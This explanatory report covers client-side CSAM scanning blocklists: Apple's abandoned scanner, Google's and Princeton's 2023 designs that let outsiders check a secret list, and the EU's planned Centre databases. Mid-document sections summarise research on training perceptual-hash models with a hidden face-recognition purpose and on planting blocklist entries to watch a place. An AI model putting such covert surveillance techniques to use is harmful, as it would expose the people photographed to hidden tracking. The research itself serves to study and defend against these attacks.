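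In early September 2021, less than a month after publishing the two-jurisdiction rule, Apple postponed the launch "to collect input and make improvements", according to IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*. Apple never published an improved version, and in December 2022 it told journalists that it had dropped the scanner. At about the same time, it announced that it would extend end-to-end encryption to more of iCloud. Apple said in its statement that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data".

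In a letter dated 31 August 2023, Apple explained why it had abandoned the plan, after a new campaign group called the Heat Initiative asked it to bring the scanner back (Apple, 2023). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company had concluded the plan was "not practically possible" without endangering its users' security and privacy, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reported. He added that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search encrypted messages too. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes these passages.

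Apple had rejected a similar argument in 2021 by promising to refuse such demands, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) noted. Neuenschwander apparently no longer thought that a promise, even one backed by the two-jurisdiction rule and an audit, was enough to keep the scanner to its original purpose, though he did not say that anyone had found a flaw in the rule. Apple also had commercial reasons to end a dispute that was damaging its reputation for privacy, so the letter may not fully explain its motives.

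### Lawsuits, and checks that need no list

Apple's decision to abandon the scanner has since led to lawsuits from people who wanted it. In 2024 two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued over images of their childhood abuse that people had stored and shared on iCloud. They sought to represent about 2,680 victims and estimated the damages at $32.8 billion, according to the Chinese news report *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (IT之家, 2026). They said in their complaint that Apple had announced NeuralHash, a system to detect such images, and then abandoned it.

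Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in San Jose, dismissed the case in July 2026. She ruled that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, covered Apple. No federal law required the company to look for CSAM with existing technology or to develop new technology to do so. According to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*, she said the victims "deserve better" but that lawmakers would have to solve the problem. The plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again, though they were considering an appeal.

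West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026, and it was still pending in July. The state described it as the first by a government body over the distribution of CSAM on Apple's storage service. If a court or legislature requires Apple to scan, Apple will find it hard to keep its promise to refuse government demands, and someone else may decide which curators it must use.

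Meanwhile, Apple has concentrated on Communication Safety, a tool that has no blocklist. Apple announced it alongside the scanner in 2021 and released it that December, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. When a parent turns it on for a child's phone, a classifier (a program trained on examples to recognise a type of picture) checks the pictures the child sends or receives for nudity. If it finds any, the phone blurs the picture and warns the child. Apple originally planned to let parents choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead anyway, but it removed that option before the release. Apple stated that the feature did not compare pictures with any database or send reports to the company or the police.

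Political pressure has helped make such tools more important. Britain is following Australia in banning under-16s from social media, and Apple and Google have promised parents more controls, according to TechRadar's *Apple's new Child Safety features*. Apple devoted a large part of its 2026 developer conference presentation to the subject. An online-safety expert told TechRadar that the new features were real progress but "don't get to where the harm is happening", and that leaving so much to app developers was risky.

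A classifier does not use a list of hashes, so nobody can plant a hash in it and no curator has to supply entries. It can also recognise pictures nobody has seen before. But outsiders cannot work out what it forbids from its parameters any more easily than from a list of hashes. What it flags depends on the examples its makers trained it on, and they can add a new category by retraining it. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone who controls the training can also hide a trigger that makes it react to one particular picture.

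Outsiders can test Apple's classifier because the phone shows its result. A researcher can send thousands of pictures to a test phone and see which ones it blurs, much as Citizen Lab tested the engraving filter. This would probably reveal whether the classifier blurred protest photographs in general, though it could easily miss a hidden trigger for one particular photograph. Errors also do limited harm as long as the result stays on the phone. If a government required the same classifier to report what it found, a family's holiday photos could bring the parents under suspicion. The phone's owner might also no longer see the result, which would prevent this kind of testing.

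## Cryptographic designs that let outsiders check a secret list

Apple's root hash could show only that every phone had the same list, and a broader audit was to take place in a secure room on Apple's campus. In 2023 two teams published designs that give outsiders more to check. Thomas and colleagues, at Google, designed a blocklist in which only the user learns that a file has matched. Scheffler and colleagues, at Princeton University, kept the kind of scanner Apple had proposed, in which the company learns about matches, and added proofs that the public can verify.

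### How Google's design prepares the list

Suppose a curator of malware hashes has listed a PDF of a leaked government report. The file is harmless, so the entry is either a mistake or a favour to somebody in government.

The curator computes the PDF's SHA-256 hash, gives the entry a serial number and digitally signs the hash. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The enforcer receives the serial number, hash and signature. The curator keeps the PDF and shows it only to privileged auditors.

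The enforcer decides which hashes to use, and might require signatures from at least two curators. It then scrambles each hash with a secret number, B, and computes a lookup value and a key from the result. The lookup value identifies the entry, and the key encrypts the curators' signatures. Every phone downloads the full list of lookup values and encrypted signatures. The phone's owner can see how long the list is, but cannot decrypt an entry without both the enforcer's help and the hash of the file that the entry represents.

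The enforcer also records each new version of the list in a public log, a Merkle tree with one entry per version. It signs a checkpoint that contains the log's root hash, its length and the time. The phone hashes the list it receives and uses the hash to check that the list is the latest version in the log. The enforcer could still show different logs to different people, so the design has it publish the checkpoints or get independent witnesses to sign them.

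Anyone can also check that the enforcer has not altered or deleted old versions in the log. Suppose the log had two versions and the root p when an auditor last checked it, and now has four versions and the root R. The enforcer supplies q, the hash that covers the two new versions, and the auditor confirms that H(p, q) = R. If the enforcer had changed the old versions, the two sides would not match. An enforcer that blocked a file the day before an election and unblocked it the next day would therefore leave two extra dated versions in the log, although the log would not show which file had changed.

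### One blocked file, step by step

When a user receives a PDF in an encrypted chat, the phone must check whether the file is on the secret list without telling the enforcer which file it is. The phone uses private set intersection, as Apple's scanner does, but here the phone learns the result and the enforcer does not.

The phone picks a random number, A, and sends the enforcer a blinded request:

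Request = H(file)^A

H(file) is the file's hash, and ^ means "to the power of". The enforcer raises the request to the power of its own secret, B, and sends back the result. The phone then removes A:

((H(file)^A)^B)^(1/A) = H(file)^B

This is the scrambled hash from which the enforcer computed the entry. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, but the same steps work in a toy version with ordinary numbers, where every result is the remainder after division by 23:

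1. The PDF's hash is 3, and the phone picks A = 4. It computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12.
2. The enforcer's secret is B = 5. It computes 12^5 = 248,832, which leaves 18, and sends back 18.
3. The phone has to undo the power of 4. With these numbers, raising the result to the power of 3 does so. It computes 18^3 = 5,832, which leaves 13.
4. The enforcer got the same number when it prepared the list, because 3^5 = 243, which also leaves 13. The phone turns 13 into a lookup value and finds it on the list.

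The enforcer saw only the number 12. The phone would also have sent 12 if the file's hash had been 8 and the phone had picked A = 7, so the enforcer can't learn anything about the file from the request.

The phone also turns 13 into the key, decrypts the curators' signatures and checks them against the PDF's hash. If all the signatures are valid, it blocks the file or warns the user. Otherwise, it treats the file as harmless. It does not report anything to anyone.

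The phone must make a request for every file, because skipping the obviously harmless ones would reveal to the enforcer that the rest were not obviously harmless. The enforcer can still count a phone's requests and see when they arrive.

Because the phone sees the result, people, including offenders, can test this list by trial and error, which Apple's scanner would have prevented. To stop offenders from working out the list by trying millions of files, the enforcer has to limit how many requests each phone makes. That limit would also hinder researchers who want to test the list as Citizen Lab tested Apple's engraving filter.

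### Taking the evidence to a journalist or a court

The user can give the PDF and the decrypted signatures to a journalist, who can check them without anyone's permission. The journalist hashes the PDF and tests each signature with the curator's public key. If a signature is valid, the curator cannot deny having signed that hash. It also cannot claim that it meant another file, because nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The journalist's own phone should block the PDF too, unless the enforcer has since changed the list.

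The journalist may be able to date the entry. As long as the enforcer keeps the same secret number, B, the PDF has the same lookup value in every version of the list. Anyone who has saved old versions can find the first one that contains that value.

Complaining still reveals that the user had the file. Thomas and colleagues suggest complaining through an intermediary who conceals the user's identity, or using Tor, a network that hides where messages come from. They also warn that keeping the evidence can harm the user, because police who force someone to unlock a phone could find cryptographic proof that it had warned its owner about a forbidden file. It may be safer for phones to delete each result at once unless the user asks to keep it.

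Correcting a mistake takes extra work because a signature stays mathematically valid after the curator changes its mind, so an enforcer could keep using it. Making signatures expire solves this. Curators either change their keys regularly or date each signature, and phones ignore the old ones. A wrong entry then lapses unless a curator signs it again, but curators must also keep renewing every correct entry, on a schedule that suits the enforcer and the other curators.

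### What the fast and compact versions cost

The version described so far is fast but takes up space on the phone. Each entry needs 98 bytes with one curator's signature, and each additional curator adds 64 bytes. Thomas and colleagues also designed a compact version that leaves the list on the enforcer's server.

In the compact version, the enforcer sorts the entries into buckets. The phone makes the blinded request as before, then fetches the one bucket that could contain the file's lookup value. To hide its choice, it uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose there are three buckets, containing 40, 52 and 67, and the phone wants the second. It sends encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each bucket's value by the matching encrypted number and adds the results: 0 × 40 + 1 × 52 + 0 × 67 = 52.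 The phone decrypts the answer, and the server never learns which bucket it sent. Thomas and colleagues took this step from Kulshrestha and Mayer's *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*.

They measured both versions on a Pixel 6 Pro and on an older Pixel 2 XL, with one curator's signature per entry:

| | Fast version | Compact version |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the phone for a million entries | 98 MB | None |
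| Phone's computing time per file, Pixel 6 Pro | 0.17 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Phone's computing time per file, Pixel 2 XL | 0.68 ms | 17 ms |
| Data sent per file | 32 bytes | 93 KB |
| Data received per file | 32 bytes | 10 KB |
| Server's computing time per file | 0.076 ms | 1.4 s (870,000 entries) |

These figures leave out network delays, which would account for most of the wait in the fast version. They are also based on a file of only 32 bytes. Hashing a real photograph or video takes longer, though an app may already have to hash the file for other reasons.

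The fast version would be practical on most current phones. A list of 3.5 million hashes, as long as the one NCMEC was hosting in 2019, would take up about 343 MB. The compact version would be expensive to run because its server needs roughly 18,000 times as much computing time per file, and each check against 3.5 million entries would take 4.6 seconds of server time. An attacker could also overload the server easily, since a request takes the phone only a few thousandths of a second. The phone would probably also receive more data in practice, because the server sends a hash of every bucket so that the phone can check its own bucket against the public log. For 870,000 entries, those hashes alone come to about 260 KB.

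A server that answers each request individually might also fake a match. Google's design prevents this with its signatures. In *Credibility in Private Set Membership*, Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues prevent it without signatures, for services that warn people about leaked passwords. The user scrambles the password irreversibly, encrypts the result and sends it. To claim a match, the server has to return the original password, which it can do only if the password is in its database. This works for passwords that are hard to guess. Applied to files, the method would stop an enforcer from faking a match with a document it had never seen, but the enforcer could still list any document it had seen.

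Both of Google's versions depend on phones running the proper software, since anyone who modifies a phone can skip the check. The enforcer must also keep its secret number safe, because anyone who had both that number and a copy of the list could test files against the list without limit.

### Three public proofs for scanners that report matches

Scheffler and colleagues designed their proofs for services that match private pictures against a secret list of CSAM hashes. They call the proofs practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. Their code extends the matching protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues wrote for Apple, according to the *public-verification* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

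First, the public can use a cryptographic certificate to verify which outside groups approved the hash set. Under Apple's two-jurisdiction rule, people would have had to trust Apple and its auditor about where the hashes came from. The code uses BLS signatures, which can combine many signers' approval into one short signature, so adding groups need not make the certificate longer. The certificate is only as reliable as the groups' inspection, because a group can produce a valid signature without looking at the pictures.

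A service can also prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, but it is difficult to do this without revealing what is on it. *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) describes a simple method for lists that are not secret. Suppose the hashes, in order, are 12, 31, 58 and 77. The publisher builds a Merkle tree from the neighbouring pairs: 12 and 31, 31 and 58, 58 and 77. To prove that 40 is absent, the publisher shows that 31 and 58 are neighbours. If the publisher sorted the list honestly, 40 cannot be on it. But the proof reveals two entries, which would not be acceptable for a list of abuse images.

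A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the toy version of Apple's scanner, the secret number is 7 and calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101. Suppose a newspaper wants to confirm that its photograph, whose hash is 30, is not in the table of forbidden pictures on every phone. Apple computes 7 × 30 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 8. It publishes the 8 with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same secret number as for the table. Anyone can then see that 8 is not in the table, without learning which pictures are.

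Such a proof can also expose an attack that inspecting the pictures would miss, in which someone alters an abuse image to have the same hash as the photograph. Adding the altered image to the list would put the photograph's hash on it, so the service could not prove that the hash was absent.

The proof covers only the picture somebody asks about, though, and a slightly cropped copy may have a different hash. It can reassure people about a famous protest photograph but not about one they have never seen. The service also cannot let everyone ask about any picture, because offenders would use the answers to find out which of their images they could share without being flagged.

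The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn about false positive matches. Under Apple's plan, a phone's owner could not tell whether a photo had matched, so people might never have learned that their innocent pictures had reached a reviewer. An immediate notice would warn suspects of an investigation and help offenders test the list, which is a good reason to delay it. Even a late notice would let people complain and give outsiders their first direct evidence of how often the scanner was wrong.

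### Valid signatures on wrong entries

A signature shows who listed a file but not whether the listing was right. The analyst may have misjudged somebody's age, been fooled by an altered image or given in to pressure, and the signature would still be valid. Thomas and colleagues treat deciding whether an item is harmful as outside their protocol's scope.

Their design works best against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. A curator that depends on its reputation may be one, but a government that openly orders a company to block a document is not, since it will hardly mind if a journalist proves that the document is on the list. Abelson and colleagues expect "enormous pressure" to widen any scanner's scope, and neither design removes it.

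Thomas and colleagues also admit that they rely on users to report wrong entries and on somebody to correct them. Without that, they write, the system carries "significant, albeit known, risks for censorship". They take no position on whether anyone should adopt the system.

### Exact matches and edited pictures

Google's design matches only exact copies because it uses SHA-256. This works for web addresses and for malware files that circulate unchanged, but it is a serious limitation for pictures, which people and apps often compress or edit.

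Replacing SHA-256 with a perceptual hash would not fully solve the problem. The blinded request can only test whether two hashes are identical, because blinding destroys any resemblance between similar hashes. Apple's scanner had the same restriction and relied on NeuralHash to give edited copies exactly the same hash. Other researchers have built private systems that find near matches, but according to Thomas and colleagues these are either slow or reveal something about the picture.

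A perceptual hash would also weaken the user's evidence. A curator that had signed the hash of a protest photograph could claim it was listing an abuse image with the same hash, and a journalist who cannot legally look at the abuse image could not check the claim.

### A hash function that also recognises a face

Modern perceptual hash functions, including NeuralHash, are machine-learning models with millions of adjustable numbers, so whoever trains one can teach it more than one task. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues tested whether a government agency that supplied the hash function could use it to find pictures of a particular person.

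Researchers trained ten models to detect copies of known images and also to recognise one person's face, with a different target for each model. They trained ten ordinary models only to detect copies. In a difficult test, the models with a hidden purpose found 49.3% of the copies, and the ordinary ones found 49.5%. But the typical model with a hidden purpose also recognised 67% of new photographs of its target, compared with about 1% for the ordinary models. It hardly ever recognised anyone else.

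In the typical case, slightly more than half of the pictures that a model's face recognition matched to its target showed other people. These errors may not matter much to an agency that can look through the matches itself. They also would not attract attention, because the complete scanner produced false matches at a similar rate with either kind of model. In a separate test on 1.4 million ordinary images, it produced about 2,770 per million with the typical hidden-purpose model and 2,870 with an ordinary one.

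To activate the hidden purpose, the agency also needs an entry on the blocklist. Jain and colleagues needed only one, which they made by altering an image so that it looked almost unchanged but had a hash that matched the target's face. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. In a real system, an auditor would see an abuse image that belonged on the list.

Auditing the list alone would miss this attack, because the face recognition is in the hash function. Jain and colleagues argue that inspecting the model would probably not reveal it either, since its internal activity looks normal, but they do not claim the attack is undetectable. An auditor who tried the scanner on photographs of the right person would soon notice it, but would have to know whom to test.

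Most of the proofs in the two 2023 designs would not help. Every phone would have the same model and list, the curators' signatures would be valid, and the outside groups would approve the planted image in good faith. Telling users about false matches might work better, because people whose family photos had matched would eventually find out and might notice that the same person was in all of them. A scanner that uses SHA-256 avoids the problem because SHA-256 is a fixed, public function that nobody can retrain. Google's restriction to exact copies therefore also gives some protection.

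### Planted entries that watch a place

An attacker who cannot supply the hash function may still be able to add entries to the list. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), Hooda, Labunets and colleagues studied how an attacker could use such entries to watch a place. Their example is a room in an art gallery. Visitors photograph the paintings and each other, and if their phones match these photos to planted entries and send them for review, the attacker sees much of what a camera in the room would have recorded. If the scanner also identifies the phones' owners, the attacker learns who was there.

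The researchers tested the idea on NeuralHash and PDQ, Facebook's perceptual hash function, using pictures they had taken themselves or collected from Instagram. By planting 5% of the list's entries, they achieved a surveillance rate of more than 40%, which is roughly the share of photos from the location that the scanner would catch. As in the face-recognition experiment, an attacker would disguise the planted entries as illegal images that a curator would accept. *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (2024) is a later version of the study.

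Planting 5% of the list that Concentrix audited for NCMEC would take about 27,000 files. The attack needs many entries because people photograph a room from many angles, and turning a picture by five degrees changes more than a tenth of its hash under either function. A curator might well notice thousands of altered images from one source, and signatures on each entry would help an auditor trace them. The risk is more realistic if the attacker controls a curator or if the list is short.

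Hooda and colleagues also found that scanners better at recognising edited copies of illegal images were easier to use for surveillance. Improving a perceptual hash to catch more abuse images may therefore make this attack easier.

### Adding institutions to the threat model

A cryptographer usually proves that a protocol is secure on the assumption that the data going into it is what it should be. For a blocklist, much of the risk lies in that assumption. Canetti and colleagues, in their 2026 paper for the USENIX Security conference, propose that designers describe a system in three layers:

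- the cryptographic core, whose behaviour they can prove
- the surrounding software, which should behave as they intend but might not
- the decisions of people and institutions, for which no program can define the right answer

Designers then trace every piece of data to its source. In Apple's plan, an administrator at NCMEC chose the pictures from which the hashes were made, and nothing in the mathematics constrained that choice. Canetti and colleagues compare two descriptions of the system, one saying that it can reveal only CSAM to Apple's staff and the other that it can reveal only pictures that an NCMEC administrator has designated as CSAM. Only the second fits the design, and it makes clear how much the system depends on one organisation.

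In Google's protocol, the mathematics can establish that a certain curator signed the hash of the leaked PDF, but people must decide whether the PDF is malware and whether to act on the journalist's story.

Tracing the data in this way raised many of the objections critics had already made to Apple's plan, and also revealed the weakness in its threshold that nobody seems to have noticed before. Canetti and colleagues suggest that both the system and the public reaction might have been different if Apple had done this before the announcement. Designers using the method can still miss threats. It is also poorly suited to analysing perceptual hash functions, because nobody can define their behaviour exactly, so it might not have uncovered a hidden face recogniser.

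### No known deployment

No company appears to have used either of the 2023 designs. The Princeton team's code was last changed in December 2022, according to the catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the same month Apple confirmed it had dropped the scanner the code was meant for. As of the catalogue's last check in January 2025, no other programmer had made a public copy of the code to build on.

In Google's design, private file lookup is more developed than the parts that make the enforcer accountable. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes how a device can blind a query and check it against a set that Google holds, keeping both the query and the set private. The device learns whether the item is in the set, but it doesn't receive a curator's signature that its user could show to a journalist.

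## The EU Centre and its planned databases of indicators

The European Union plans to make curators accountable mainly through law, whereas cryptographers have tried to do so with mathematical proofs. Under the EU's draft Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, a new public agency, the EU Centre, would keep databases of "indicators", such as hashes and web addresses, that companies and the police could use to find CSAM. Companies in Europe now depend largely on charities' lists, especially NCMEC's.

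The European Commission proposed the regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", in May 2022. The European Parliament settled its position in November 2023, and the Council, which represents the member governments, settled most of its own in November 2025. Since December 2025 the three institutions have been negotiating a common text in meetings called trilogues, with six held so far and another due on 8 December 2026. Most of the public argument has been about which messages companies may scan. The negotiators have had less trouble agreeing on the databases.

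In February 2026 the Council's Cypriot presidency circulated a table of the three positions on the Centre. The table, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), also gives the wording negotiators had provisionally agreed on.

### How a photograph would become an entry

Suppose that police in one member state search a suspect's laptop and find an explicit photograph of a young woman. They judge her to be 16, but she was 19 when she took it. Under the draft, the photograph would go through four stages:

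1. An authority in that country identifies the photograph as CSAM.
2. The country submits it to the Centre under Article 36, normally through its Coordinating Authority, the body that each government must appoint to oversee the regulation.
3. The Centre generates an indicator from the photograph under Article 44 and adds it to a database.
4. Companies and police forces ask for access under Article 46. They must state their purpose, and the Centre decides case by case whether access is necessary and proportionate.

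The process can also start when a company reports a suspicious picture. The Centre passes the report to the police unless it is "manifestly unfounded". If the police assess the picture and conclude that it is CSAM, it comes back to the Centre as a submission. Parliament wants to give the police one month for this, or three in complex cases, while the Council wants two months, or six in complex ones.

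The draft's Article 44 would let the Centre generate indicators "solely" from material that national authorities have identified, so the Centre would not choose the entries itself. It could not copy the lists of NCMEC or the IWF unless a European authority first identified each picture. The Centre's list would therefore be shorter at the start, but it would also keep out other curators' mistakes.

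The EU Centre would have three databases: one for known CSAM, one for new CSAM and one for grooming, which the draft calls the solicitation of children. Only the first resembles the lists that companies use today. An indicator for a picture that nobody has seen before would have to be more general than a hash, such as the parameters of a classifier. The negotiators have endorsed the three databases but postponed defining the indicators until they settle what companies may search for.

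The first database would also include a list of web addresses. The Council wanted separate lists for blocking a page and for removing it from search results. The provisional text has one list "for the purpose of this Regulation", which is looser wording. The Centre would have to check regularly that each address still met the conditions for listing. This would help the owner of a hacked website. The Queensland dentist may have ended up on the Australian list because of a hack.

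### Police officers, independent authorities or judges

The institutions have disagreed most about the first stage, because whoever identifies the photograph effectively decides what companies look for.

| | Commission (2022) | Parliament (2023) | Council (2025) | Draft agreement (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies material | Coordinating Authorities, courts or other independent authorities | The same, "subject to judicial validation" | "Competent" authorities | Open |
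| Who submits it | Coordinating Authorities | Coordinating Authorities | Coordinating Authorities or other competent authorities | Open |
| Why companies get access | To carry out detection or blocking orders | To carry out such orders, but without the grooming database | To scan voluntarily or carry out blocking orders | Open |
| How long the Centre keeps its records on an entry | As long as the entry exists | As long as the entry exists | No longer than the entry exists | Exactly as long as the entry exists |

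The Council would change the Commission's "independent" authorities to "competent" ones, which might include the police. The officers who found the young woman's photograph could then identify it as CSAM and send it straight to the Centre. Parliament wanted a judge to confirm their decision.

Parliament and the Council moved closer in 2026. At the trilogue of 26 February, Parliament showed openness to the Council's choice of authorities and to "adequate judicial oversight", according to the Council of the EU's note of 6 March 2026. In return, it wanted all submissions to go through the Coordinating Authorities and extra safeguards on the authorities themselves. But the Council's note of 22 June 2026 still listed the matter as open. Parliament insisted that the authorities be functionally independent, and the Council rejected this because of the police. A week later, the negotiators reached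 compromises on almost the whole regulation except detection, as Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, so they may since have settled this point too.

A judge would mainly protect against deliberate misuse. A government that wanted to list a protest photograph would need a court's approval, and a police force could not list its critics on its own authority, as the Finnish police did. Even this protection has limits, since Finland's highest administrative court eventually sided with the police. A judge would be less useful against honest mistakes, because judges are probably no better than police officers at guessing a stranger's age. The 19-year-old's photograph might well be listed anyway.

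A judge who spent one minute on each file would need about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year, to review 100,000 files. Several existing databases hold millions of hashes, so courts would probably have to approve files in batches or check samples. A judge would also know the police's conclusion, which makes a second opinion less valuable, as the Dutch experiment suggested.

None of the three versions requires a second country to agree to an indicator. Apple planned to discard any hash that came from only one jurisdiction. The Centre would accept a submission from any of the 27 member states and offer the indicator to companies in all of them, so the least careful national authority would in effect set the standard for the whole list.

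### The controls on the Centre

Under Article 46, only the Centre's staff and auditors "duly authorised by the Executive Director" may use the databases directly. All three institutions had the same wording and endorsed it in February. The Executive Director would therefore decide who audits the Centre. NCMEC also chose its own auditor, and the Concentrix audit was still informative. But if the Executive Director never authorised an outside auditor, the article would give universities and journalists no way to require one.

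An auditor might also have trouble seeing what the Centre had listed, because the databases of indicators would hold no pictures. The Centre must keep "records of the submissions", but Article 44 does not specify whether those records include the submitted pictures. If they don't, an auditor could confirm that a national authority had submitted the young woman's photograph but couldn't tell that the authority was wrong about her age.

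The Centre must also regularly verify that its data is complete, accurate, up to date and still necessary, and immediately correct or delete any that is not. This is a firmer duty than British law places on the IWF. But audits are required only "where appropriate", and the article does not set a timetable or sample size, or require the Centre to publish an error rate.

The Executive Director would answer to a Management Board, which would assess the director's work with support from the Commission. The Commission or a third of the board's voting members could request the director's dismissal. Parliament would name a non-voting independent expert to the board. The expert could hear about a problem and object to how the board handled it, but boards do not normally review individual database entries.

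The Centre would also have a Fundamental Rights Officer, with tasks modelled on those of the equivalent officer at Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's officer advises the agency and monitors whether it respects people's rights, but cannot veto its decisions. A similar officer at the Centre could press for a proper audit or investigate a pattern of complaints, but could not remove a photograph from the list.

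The Commission would make some of the most important choices about the databases. It could set rules on their types and content, and on access to them, through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers granted by a law. EU treaties limit delegated acts to non-essential matters, and Parliament or the Council can object to them. Article 44 also restricts all three databases to child sexual abuse, so the Commission could not use a delegated act to add terrorist propaganda.

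But it could make technical choices that affect which pictures match, such as how loose a perceptual hash to use. In the Council of the EU's note of 29 May 2026, the presidency asked governments to limit the Commission's power to five years at a time. The power would then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposed it.

### What an outsider could learn about a wrong entry

Suppose the young woman uploads her photograph to a service that scans with the Centre's list. The company finds a match and reports her. She looks young, so the report is not manifestly unfounded, and the Centre forwards it to the police. Under the provisionally agreed rules on reporting, the company does not tell her for six months, so she may first hear about the entry when an officer contacts her.

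She can then prove her age, and the police can conclude that the photograph is lawful. Under Article 36, the Coordinating Authority must pass this conclusion on to the Centre. Parliament also asked that the Centre delete such material from its reports and tell Europol that the report was unfounded. Each report includes the indicators associated with the picture, so the Centre's staff should be able to trace the wrong entry and delete it.

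Deleting the entry would also remove most of the explanation for the mistake. The Commission had proposed that the Centre keep the records behind an entry for at least as long as the entry existed. The Council changed this minimum to a maximum, and the provisional text combines the two, with records kept "for as long as but no longer than" the entry exists. When the Centre deleted the entry, it would also have to delete the records of who submitted the photograph and how the Centre processed it. If the woman then asked which country had listed her as a victim of child abuse, and why, the Centre might be unable to tell her.

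This rule is reasonable because the records concern either an abused child or, as here, an innocent adult, and neither would want an agency to keep information about an explicit picture longer than it needs to. But the Centre could protect their privacy and still keep a short note, without the picture, of the date, the submitting authority and the reason for deletion. The draft could also have required a public log of root hashes, which would at least have preserved evidence that the list had changed.

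The Centre would have to log each time it collected, consulted, disclosed or erased personal data. In May, the presidency proposed deleting these logs after three years and showing them on request to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions. The woman could complain to the Supervisor, who could find out whether the Centre had handled her data lawfully, but this provision would not give her the right to see the logs herself.

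People who never trigger a match would find it much harder to discover a wrong entry, because they could not search the databases or test pictures on a scanner that showed them no result. The draft gives people the right to ask their Coordinating Authority about reports of abuse material that depicts them. Legislators wrote this right for victims, but an adult who suspected that an authority had misjudged her age might also be able to use it to find a wrong entry.

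The public would mostly have to rely on annual statistics, and these may not show which kinds of entry cause mistakes. In March the presidency was still asking governments whether the Centre could keep manifestly unfounded reports if it anonymised them. By June the provisional agreement was that the Centre would neither forward nor keep them. That is better for the people in the reports, but the Centre would lose good evidence of faulty entries, such as a thousand obviously false matches to a single entry.

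### Europol's access to the data

Europol would be one of the main users of the databases. Under the provisional text, Europol and national police forces could use the indicators to investigate suspected child sexual abuse. Europol could also see the reports that companies send to the Centre.

In September 2023 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network described the minutes of a July 2022 meeting between Europol and the Commission, held two months after the Commission proposed the regulation. According to the journalists, Europol's officials wanted the Centre to pass on all the data without filtering, because even an innocent picture might contain something useful to the police. The officials also suggested extending detection to other kinds of crime.

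The negotiators have not given Europol either of these things. Europol would have to justify each request for personal data, and it would not receive manifestly unfounded reports. Parliament had wanted to withhold every unfounded report, but it accepted the Council's word "manifestly". A family's obviously innocent beach photograph should therefore stay out of Europol's files, but the 19-year-old's photograph could enter them and remain there until somebody corrected the mistake.

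In May the presidency also asked whether the Centre should publish how many of Europol's requests it had granted and refused. These figures would be one of the few public signs of the Centre's independence. If it received 500 requests a year and never refused one, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the case-by-case assessment was a formality. The Commission's original plan to put the Centre in The Hague, where Europol has its headquarters, also raised doubts about the Centre's independence. The institutions are now choosing the seat through a separate procedure.

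Searching for suspected child abuse is still a narrower purpose than the one Europol reportedly had in mind, and using the databases for other crimes would require a new law. The reported request matters more as a warning about what may happen later, because it came before the Centre existed, and Europol would have more reason to ask again if a working detection system were already nearby.

### One public list for the whole EU

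The best argument for the Centre is that companies already scan with secret lists from NCMEC, the IWF and others, and European legislators have little influence over how those organisations choose their entries. The Centre would have to follow a legal definition, keep records and correct mistakes, and a data-protection authority would supervise it. Because it would be an EU agency, courts could review its acts. Public money would fund it, whereas the IWF depends largely on membership fees from companies that use its list.

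Under the Council's position, victims could also ask the Centre for help in getting pictures of their abuse taken down, and the Centre would check whether the company had acted, according to CADE's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules*. Victims now may have to deal separately with dozens of companies, so one public office with legal powers would be a considerable improvement for them.

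With a single list, one thorough audit would cover every company that uses it, but a mistake would also do more damage. If the IWF wrongly lists a picture today, services that don't use its hashes may still accept it. If the Centre wrongly listed one, companies throughout the EU could reject it and report its owner at about the same time.

Critics also fear that legislators will find further uses for a central list once it is running. The negotiators have already agreed in principle to have the regulation cover written instructions on how to find, groom and abuse children, to match changes to the EU's criminal law on child sexual abuse. Few people would object to that, but it extends detection from pictures to text, where it is harder to tell a manual from a novel or a police training document.

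The EU could not add a new category secretly, because the Commission would have to propose a law and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. Negotiations on this law have lasted more than four years, and journalists have published many of the confidential documents. The law offers much less protection against a single wrong entry. If one country's police submitted a political photograph as CSAM and no judge reviewed it, the Centre's staff might be the only people able to notice.

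### What was still open in early December 2026

How the databases are used depends on a dispute about private messages. Scanning such messages would normally break the EU's rules on confidential communications, so in 2021 legislators passed an interim regulation that allowed some companies to scan voluntarily. Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* records, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. On 23 July the Council gave final approval to a new version, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). It lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

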